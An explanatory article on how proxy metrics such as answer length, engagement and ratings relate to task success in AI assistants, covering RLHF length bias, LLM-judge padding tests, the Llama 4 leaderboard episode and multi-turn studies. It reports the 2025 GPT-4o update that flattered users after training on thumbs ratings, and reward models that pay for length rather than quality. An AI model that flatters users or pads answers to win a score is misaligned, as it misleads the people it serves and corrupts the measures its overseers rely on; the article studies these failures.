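# Proxy metrics and outcome metrics: response length, engagement and task success in AI assistants

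## What are proxy metrics and outcome metrics, and why are proxies used?

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure, or try to improve, because they expect it to track a result that is harder to measure. An outcome metric measures the result itself. For an AI assistant, the result is usually a completed task, such as getting a refund through a shop's support chatbot or getting code that runs from ChatGPT. Common proxies are answer length, user ratings and time spent in conversation.

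Suppose a retailer's support assistant handles 1,000 conversations a week and solves the customer's problem in 600 of them. The team then instructs the assistant to explain more. Its average answer grows from 80 words to 200, and customers send five messages per conversation instead of three. On a dashboard that uses length to measure thoroughness and message count to measure interest, both measures improve. But the assistant now solves only 540 problems a week, because the one step customers need is in the fourth paragraph and many of them miss it.

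The retailer is imaginary, and results from real products vary. According to Intercom's *A more natural, empathetic Fin* (2025), an update to the software company's support assistant, Fin, made its answers 10% shorter on average, and both customer satisfaction and the number of customers who confirmed that their problem was solved went up. The update also made the tone warmer, so the shorter answers may have contributed little to these gains. By contrast, Sher, in *Customize the length of Fin’s answers [beta]*, an undated Intercom help page, reports that the resolution rate, the share of conversations that Intercom counts as solved, is 2% higher on the "Comprehensive" setting than on "Succinct".

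The number of messages in the retailer's story is an engagement metric, a measure of how much people use a product, such as turns in a conversation, time spent or return visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) uses "engagement" more narrowly, for actions such as clicks and comments, and calls return visits "retention". Both measure use, and people use things for many reasons. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people may reply to a post because it makes them angry, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Similarly, a user may send an assistant a fifth message out of curiosity or to ask the same question again.

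Alibaba's developers judged their sports assistant, which answers questions about players and games, largely by proxies. In *Sports Agent*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared an old and an upgraded version on 500 test questions, using average response length as a proxy for the richness of the answers. Average length rose from 240.8 to 621.5 characters, and factual correctness, as scored by a language model, rose from 75.8 to 86.3 out of 100. In the live product, users of the new version asked 1.36 times as many questions each, and the share who came back exactly seven days later was 2.39 times as high, though Chen and colleagues caution that the two observation periods fell in different phases of the sports calendar. None of these figures measures whether users found out what they wanted to know. The correctness score comes closest and gives some reason to think the upgrade helped,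 but the character count adds little because padding would also raise it.

### From the length of an answer to a lasting benefit

Whether a measure is a proxy or an outcome depends on what one compares it with. *Metrics by proxy* (Alpert, 2018) gives an example from web engineering, where file size stands in for page load speed, which in turn stands in for how well the company is doing. The measures that developers apply to AI assistants form a similar chain, from features of the text, such as length, to people's ratings, then to success at the task, and then to lasting benefit. Each step is closer to what people want from an assistant but harder to measure.

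Response length is the easiest proxy to measure because a computer can count it. Developers often count it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Developers, including Alibaba, have used length as a proxy for the quality a reader would see in the answer.

Ratings come from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, from paid annotators, or from an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' output. When a judge compares two systems' answers to the same questions, a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. A good rating is used as a proxy for a solved problem, often with reason. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

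But ratings can move while the answers stay exactly as they were. Tabacof (2025), in *Slower Feels Smarter?*, describes an A/B test at Intercom. An A/B test assigns users, or in this case conversations, at random to two or more versions of a product and compares their metrics; because chance decides who gets which version, a difference too large for luck must come from the versions. Intercom left 90% of conversations at normal speed and delayed Fin's replies in the rest by 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds. The resolution rate rose by up to two percentage points. Most of the rise came from customers who simply stopped writing, whom Intercom counts as helped if they have received an answer and neither complain nor ask for a person. That much the team had expected. The surprise was that the share of customers who confirmed that the answer had helped also rose, by 0.4 points at the longer delays. Tabacof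 suspects that people take a slow reply for a more careful one. So a count of resolutions, which sounds like an outcome, is partly a proxy too. (Intercom, which charges its customers by the resolution, went on making Fin faster all the same.)

Task success is itself a proxy for whether the user is better off. A student may finish an essay and learn nothing from it. There is less evidence on the link between task success and being better off, and some of it concerns mood more than tasks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people who talked with an AI over a month. A version that sought a relationship with users lifted their mood during a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more than a version that avoided one, but it did not improve their longer-term wellbeing.

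### Why developers settle for a proxy

According to Spotify's *What is a Proxy Metric?*, companies use a proxy when the outcome arrives too late, when random variation would hide a change in it during a test, or when they have no direct way to measure it. All three reasons apply to AI assistants.

Online platforms are most familiar with the problem of delayed outcomes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms care about results over a quarter or a year, but a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. A platform with more than ten million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, so it cannot wait half a year for each one. Platforms therefore typically use seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change will affect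 the number of daily users six months from now. Sigerson and colleagues add that changes to a chatbot's model or instructions may pose the same problem as changes to a ranking algorithm.

The workshop's experts thought that this shortcut usually works. Short-run and long-run effects seldom point in opposite directions, and in a Netflix analysis of 200 A/B tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Exceptions occur mostly in a few areas, including changes to content quality and prices. This is good evidence that an early reading of a business metric predicts a later one, but it doesn't show whether more use means more solved problems.

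Some outcomes arrive in time and are still too noisy to use. Netflix can see at the end of a test whether members have kept their subscriptions. But most changes to the product affect this so slightly that only a very large test would detect it, as Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains. (A "north star" is the metric by which a company directly measures its success.) The number of users that a test needs in each group is

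$$n = \frac{2\,(z + 0.84)^2\,\omega}{\tau^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the size of the effect, $\omega$ is the variance of the metric from one user to the next, $z$ is the threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because $\tau$ enters as a square, an effect half as large needs four times as many users. If 90% of members normally stay, then $\omega$ is 0.09, and with $z = 1.645$ a test needs about 11,000 members per group to detect a gain of one percentage point. A gain of a tenth of a point takes 1.1 million. How much people watch responds more strongly to such changes, so a smaller test can pick up the difference.

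Users of AI assistants also rarely report how things went. Developers using a coding assistant rated 0.6% of their interactions, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). In a sample of 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes, compared with 10,337 cases of users repeating themselves and 4,773 of rephrasing. Repeats are a proxy and a less certain sign of dissatisfaction than dislikes, but they were about 160 times as common.

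Many outcomes that matter occur outside the product. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives, as an example of good use, a person who wants help preparing for a tough conversation with their boss. Whether the help was any good becomes clear only in that conversation, which OpenAI can't observe. The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to what is useful. That is a sensible proxy, but it doesn't directly measure whether the help worked.

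A simple proxy is also easy to act on. Alpert notes that if twenty engineers each cut 5 kilobytes from a website's code, the page is 100 kilobytes smaller and almost certainly faster, but few engineers can predict how a given edit will affect loading times on users' phones.

### Watching, choosing and training

The damage an imperfect proxy can do depends on how developers use it. They can monitor it on a dashboard, release whichever version of the assistant scores higher on it in an A/B test, or train on it, which means an algorithm adjusts the model to raise the score. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction for social media, where "maximising" a metric can mean setting it as a company goal, using it to decide on a launch, or building it into the formula that ranks each post.

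Teams can use a proxy to monitor an assistant, to choose between versions of it or to train it, and each use puts more pressure on the proxy than the last. Monitoring changes nothing until somebody acts on the number, although people do act when their promotion depends on it. Choosing can favour a version that scores better on the proxy without improving the outcome, but only as far as the few candidates differ. Training generates many answers, scores them all and moves the model towards those that scored well, including any that did so for a bad reason. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, therefore applies most strongly to training.

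In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behaviour. Before the release, the company ran a small A/B test that looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. It monitored early use over the weekend and began to withdraw the update on Monday. Because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to decide whether to launch it, the A/B test was poorly suited to catching a fault that those ratings had helped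 to cause.

### How training on human preference works

The usual method for training an assistant on people's approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps.

Developers start with a language model that can continue a text, and train it further on questions paired with good answers until it answers questions itself. This is supervised fine-tuning. Next they collect preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, together with a person's choice between them. They use the pairs to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last part altered so that it puts out a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

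$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The pairs do not include people's reasons, so if the annotators mostly picked the longer answer, because it contained more or only because it looked more thorough, the reward model can end up rewarding length.

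In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this can go badly wrong, with repeated text or a switch of language halfway through, so developers subtract a penalty from the score:

$$\text{reward} = r(x, y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

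Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart the two are. Developers estimate it by having the new model write answers and averaging $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over them. The average is zero if the two models behave identically. An answer that the new model is ten times as likely to write as the old one counts as $\log 10$, or about 2.3, in the average. Developers also choose $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the model can move from the old one to get a high score, but it is the same for a drift towards padding as for an equal drift towards better answers.

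RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining on large amounts of text. Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which bases the reward on a check of the answer, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. This is much closer to training on the outcome. No such check exists for a condolence letter or advice about a difficult boss, so for tasks like these developers still rely on the preferences of people or of models that imitate their judgement.

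## Why do longer answers receive higher scores?

Longer answers often score higher because they contain more of what the reader needs. But people, and models that imitate their judgement, also tend to treat length as a sign of quality even when the extra text adds nothing. This is called length bias. It is hard to isolate because longer answers usually contain both more useful content and more padding.

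Researchers noticed early that RLHF makes answers longer, and mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement credited to RLHF was an increase in length. They used Llama-7B, which is far weaker than current assistants, so their figures are out of date, but their methods for separating length from other factors are still useful.

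### Training on three sets of preferences

Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF on three datasets whose preferences come from different sources. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to general questions. Stack consists of technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the other answer counts as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

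The average answer length rose from 100 tokens before RLHF to 230 after it on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

The reward models' scores closely tracked answer length. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and score, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. On WebGPT, length therefore accounted for roughly half (0.72 squared) of the variation in scores between answers to the same question.

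Some of the longer answers were plainly better. One WebGPT question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before RLHF, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and went through the options in more than 150 words. Another question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The answer grew from one sentence about muscle memory to seven sentences that covered medical conditions and medication and concluded that the reason is mostly choice and comfort.

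### How much of the gain came from length?

To estimate how much of the rise in reward was due to length, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length. They sorted all answers, from before and after RLHF, into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they took the average score after RLHF minus the average score before it, and then averaged these differences across buckets, giving more weight to buckets with more answers:

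$$\text{gain from other features} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar r_b$ is the average score in the bucket. Suppose answers of about 100 tokens score 0 on average and answers of about 200 tokens score 1, both before and after training. If training moves the model from mostly short answers to mostly long ones, its overall average rises towards 1. The gain within each bucket is zero, so the whole improvement comes from length.

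On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from length. RLHF raised the average reward by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so features other than length accounted for 2% of the gain. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already near the length limit before RLHF and had little room to grow. Stack's technical questions may also depend more on content.

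The 2% figure for WebGPT is probably too low. Few answers from before and after RLHF had similar lengths, so the comparison rests on a small overlap. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a larger KL penalty, which kept the model closer to its starting point and its answers shorter. Features other than length then accounted for 15% of the gain on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

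### A reward for length alone

In a further experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length of the answer is $\mathrm{len}(y)$, and $L$ is the target length, which is 156 tokens on WebGPT, 120 on RLCD and 250 on Stack. An answer of exactly the target length scores 1. An answer half as long or one and a half times as long scores 0.5, and one twice as long scores 0.

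They then compared each trained model with the model before RLHF on 500 new prompts per dataset. Twelve simulated annotators running on OpenAI's models chose between the answers. The table gives each trained model's win rate, with its average answer length in brackets.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
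| RLHF with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone did about as well as ordinary RLHF, scoring 56% against 58% on WebGPT and 64% against 63% on RLCD. By this measure, a reward model trained on about 18,000 human comparisons worked little better than counting tokens.

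Singhal and colleagues caution that the simulated annotators may themselves be biased towards length, which would help a length-only reward. The bottom row of the table suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than length-only training, so it should have done better if the annotators simply favoured length. Instead, it lost to the starting model slightly more often than it won. Training for length therefore seems to have changed the answers in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that this is due to the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, as repetitive filler would make it do. The easiest way to write more is then to add description. Results on WebGPT and RLCD were weaker without the penalty, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

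### Where the preference for length comes from

The preference for longer answers is partly justified, because a fuller answer is more likely to cover the reader's particular case, which is usually what a reader who asked for help wants. Length matters less, or even counts against an answer, when raters judge something other than helpfulness. For example, a short refusal is often the most harmless reply. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of which answer was less harmful, and its scores correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3.

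Raters can also use length as a shortcut, because they can see at a glance which of two answers is longer, while checking both for errors takes minutes. Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that presentation sways people. Visitors to this public leaderboard type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When LMSYS (2024), the group behind the leaderboard, adjusted the rankings for length and formatting, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The small models had apparently ranked higher partly because of how their answers looked. Someone who reads every word may still prefer a longer, well-organised answer, so this result does not establish that voters used length as a shortcut.

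The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT's preference pairs, 59.6% of Stack's and 63.1% of RLCD's. RLCD had no annotators, so rushed annotation can't explain its figure. A model prompted to be helpful tends to write more than one prompted to be unhelpful. Length therefore correlates with helpfulness in that dataset, but a reward model trained on it can still learn to score length instead of helpfulness.

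These preferences for longer answers are modest, but the reward models amplified them. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would match the annotators' choices 55.7% of the time. The trained reward model's scores depended heavily on length, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two, yet it matched the annotators' choices only 61.5% of the time, a gain of about six percentage points.

Singhal and colleagues traced how this happens by recording a reward model's confidence on individual pairs of answers throughout training, meaning the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. For most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, so the model did not learn to distinguish the preferred answer from the other. When it did become confident, the longer answer was mostly the one people had preferred. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually given the higher score to a longer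 answer that people had rejected. Length is easy to detect and predicts people's preference slightly more often than not, so the model relies on it when subtler signs of quality are too hard to learn. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the effect further, because writing more reliably raises the score.

Two further checks suggest the problem wasn't limited to one small reward model. A reward model built on the larger Llama 2 13B was only slightly more accurate. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also made answers longer, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack. The length imbalance in the data wasn't the only cause either, since the correlation on RLCD was still 0.62 after Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs by length.

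### Padding some answers and cutting others

Longer answers are often better, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether LLM judges favor length itself or better answers by giving them some pairs in which the extra length was worthless and others in which it was valuable.

For the padding test, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 answers and then expand them with elaboration but no new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties, or favour the shorter answer for being concise. For the truncation test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each off at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of its length. In these pairs, the longer answer is better.

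The padding test score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The truncation test score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer.

A judge that scores answers only by length would have near-perfect truncation accuracy, and so would one that scores only by quality, because the complete answer is both longer and better. The padding score would be positive for the first judge and zero or below for the second. A judge that responded to neither length nor quality would have a padding score of about zero and would pick the complete answer about half the time.

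| Judge | Padding score | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padded answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 penalised padding, but both almost always recognised complete answers. Soumik takes the high truncation accuracy as a sign that all five judges can recognise completeness. That follows for Claude and GPT-4o, since neither generally chose longer texts. It is less certain for the other three, because a judge that only counted words would also have passed the truncation test.

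The test is also small, with only 50 pairs. Claude's −0.12 means that it chose the shorter text in six more pairs than the longer, which could be luck. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer text in 22 and 20 more pairs than the shorter, and those margins are too large to dismiss as luck. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the attempted expansion also came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the text counted as longer was the original rather than the padded version.

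How a judge scores longer answers also depends on its instructions. Soumik ran every comparison in both orders with a more demanding prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, including completeness. Claude's padding score rose from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. On a separate set of 400 comparisons with human ratings, the same procedure raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%. A judge can therefore agree more with people while also favouring padding more. Perhaps the human raters liked longer answers too, or perhaps a judge that has to score completeness gives credit for mere elaboration.

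Formatting swayed most of the judges more than length did. Soumik showed them the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two human annotators who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in at least 73% of them. (Soumik discarded the answers of a third volunteer, who picked "Response 1" all 30 times. Such answers add noise to preference data, but a bias towards length is more likely to come from raters who skim.) Long answers also tend to have more headings and lists, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting.

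Layout can't explain a preference for longer spoken answers. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) had audio models compare spoken versions of answers from Chatbot Arena. When people had rated a pair as a tie and one answer was at least five tokens longer, all the models tested tended to prefer the longer one. Even so, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of whole systems had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the human ranking. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias didn't favour any particular system. Such a bias does little harm to a ranking as long as every system benefits from it about equally, but that changes when a developer tunes a model to the voters' tastes.

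### Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A week after the launch, the released model ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

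LMArena, which by then ran the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Users noticed that the released model lacked this expressive style. LMArena said, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced changes to its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name.

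Length and formatting explain only part of the gap. When LMArena adjusted for them, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Tone probably mattered as well. In *Sentiment Control*, a later LMArena analysis, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting also lowered the experimental version's rank. These are patterns in existing votes, so the cheerful answers may often have been better. The difference in scores was also smaller than a drop of thirty places suggests, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores.

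Selection may have helped too. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately on the leaderboard before the launch and that the rules let a developer publish only the best result. Every score contains some luck from the particular voters and prompts. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would still be, on average, about two standard errors above their true level. Meta's versions presumably did differ, in which case picking the winner would also favour whichever style the voters liked most. (Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

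Training on data from the leaderboard can also raise a model's score. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They regard this as overfitting to the leaderboard, although training on real users' prompts could also make a model more useful to those users.

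The released Maverick did reasonably well on tests with right answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many capability benchmarks into one index, and its page *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 tracked at its release. This rank isn't directly comparable to the leaderboard rank because the two lists contain different models. But the released model's modest standing with voters was at least partly due to style, and the experimental version's high standing is weak evidence that it was more capable.

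## Do longer answers get more tasks done?

A preference for longer answers would do little harm if longer answers also solved more problems. Testing this requires tasks with checkable results and several answers of different lengths to each task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) has both, although it mainly examines what happens when users explain what they want bit by bit.

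The study used 600 instructions for six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools (the "Actions" task), solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Each instruction was split into pieces that together contain everything in the original, with the goal always stated first. For example, one maths problem asks how long Jay needs to get to 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the production rate, the target and the melting rate.

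GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The assistant could ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer. The conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the user had nothing left to reveal. Laban and Hayashi simulated ten conversations per instruction with each of 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Scores were 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

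### Short and long conversations about the same task

For each model and instruction, Laban and Hayashi ranked the ten conversations by average number of characters per reply. They put the two with the shortest replies in the first fifth, the next two in the second, and so on. Every fifth therefore contains the same models and instructions, so differences between the fifths cannot come from some models being wordier or some instructions calling for longer code.

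| Task | Shortest | Short | Middle | Long | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 15.4 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Database | 43.8 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| Code | 55.3 | 52.3 | 48.9 | 46.9 | 42.5 |
| Captions | 25.0 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 21.8 |
| Maths | 62.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 60.9 | 56.1 |
| Actions | 41.5 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 50.8 |
| Average | 40.7 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 38.6 | 35.6 |

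The tasks are listed by relative fall from the shortest fifth to the longest, with the largest fall first. For database queries, code, maths and Actions, the figures are the percentage of conversations that ended in a correct answer. Captions and summaries are each scored from 0 to 100, captions on overlap with a reference caption and summaries on an LLM judge's assessment of coverage and citations.

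On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the longest replies did worst. The average score barely changes across the three fifths of conversations with the shortest replies, but only because scores on the Actions task rise as replies get longer. Without that task, the average falls steadily from 40.5 to 32.4.

On Actions, the shortest replies did worst, at 41.5, and the middle fifth by length did best, at 54.2. Laban and Hayashi offer no explanation. Perhaps very short replies often left out a required detail, which would make a command to a software tool fail.

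### Did the length cause the failures?

These results are observational, so something other than length may have made the conversations with long replies fail. Laban and Hayashi suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions about things the user has not yet said, and that the model later treats those assumptions as the user's requirements.

The timing of answers supports this. On code and maths, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. A model that answers before it has the melting rate must make an assumption about melting, and may keep it after the user supplies the real figure.

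However, this also suggests that length may be little more than a sign that the model guessed. A clarifying question takes one line and a complete program takes thirty, so average length depends partly on how often the model asks instead of guessing. If so, shortening the programs would help little, and getting the model to ask first would help more.

Failure can also make answers longer. In split conversations, each new attempt at a program or query tended to be longer than the last, because the model kept adding to its earlier attempt instead of starting again. A conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has nothing left to reveal, so failed conversations include more of these longer attempts, which raise their average length. Some of the decline on code and database queries would therefore appear even if length did no harm.

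The summaries are less open to these objections. There the model writes a new summary at every turn, so it never chooses between asking and answering, and with scores this low almost no conversation can have ended early on a perfect one. The score still falls by a third from the shortest fifth to the longest. (Captions fall too, but their metric penalises words that are not in the reference, so extra length lowers the score almost by definition.)

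### Removing the model's earlier replies

If a model's earlier guesses cause later mistakes, removing them should improve accuracy. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 103 of the split maths problems by keeping all the user's messages and replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered. Models now solved some problems where they had previously carried an invented detail from turn to turn, or had concluded from a faulty argument that the problem was impossible.

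This is stronger evidence than the results from sorting conversations, because Huang and colleagues changed the conversation history themselves and kept the problem the same. It shows that earlier replies cause some of the failures. But removing a reply removes both its assumptions and its length, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

To separate the effect of earlier replies' content from that of their length, Huang and colleagues took real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-5.2 write new responses. An LLM judge found that 104 of 729 responses (14.3%) repeated an error or wrongly stuck to something from an earlier reply. For 96 of these, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated Wikipedia text or computer code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 respond again. The judge did not find the problem in any of the new responses. Huang and colleagues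 conclude that the content of the earlier replies caused the problems, not the amount of text. That is probably right, but the test was easy to pass, because a model cannot carry over a mistake that has been removed, and some of the errors would probably have disappeared on any second try.

Hiding everything the model has written also lowered the quality of its responses somewhat in 350 real conversations, as judged by GPT-5, because users refer back to earlier answers. One user, for example, asked for references and then wrote that the second one did not work. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary worked better. For three of the four models tested, quality was about as good as with the full text or better, and new responses were about 25% shorter.

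A long reply can make later replies worse in a way that people miss when they rate it alone. The whole reply, including any wrong guesses, becomes part of the model's input for the next turn.

### Excess length on simple questions

Some requests need only a few words. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench from 304 such prompts. Sixty are empty or unclear, such as a row of dots, and call for a brief request to clarify. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", at 13 characters. A model's excess on a prompt is

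$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

where $L$ is the length of its answer in characters and $B$ is the length of the short one. The overall score is the average of the model's median excess in the three groups. The table gives a selection from the 76 models tested.

| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
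| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models, was the least wordy, but newer models were only slightly wordier in general. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Differences between models, and between kinds of prompt for the same model, are much larger. GPT-4o was brief about facts but added nearly 400 characters of explanation around a one-line command, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite and wrote most when the input was meaningless.

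YapBench measures only length. Borisov and colleagues chose questions that almost any model can answer, so they did not check whether the answers were correct. An empty reply would get a perfect score, so the benchmark can't show that brief models are more useful.

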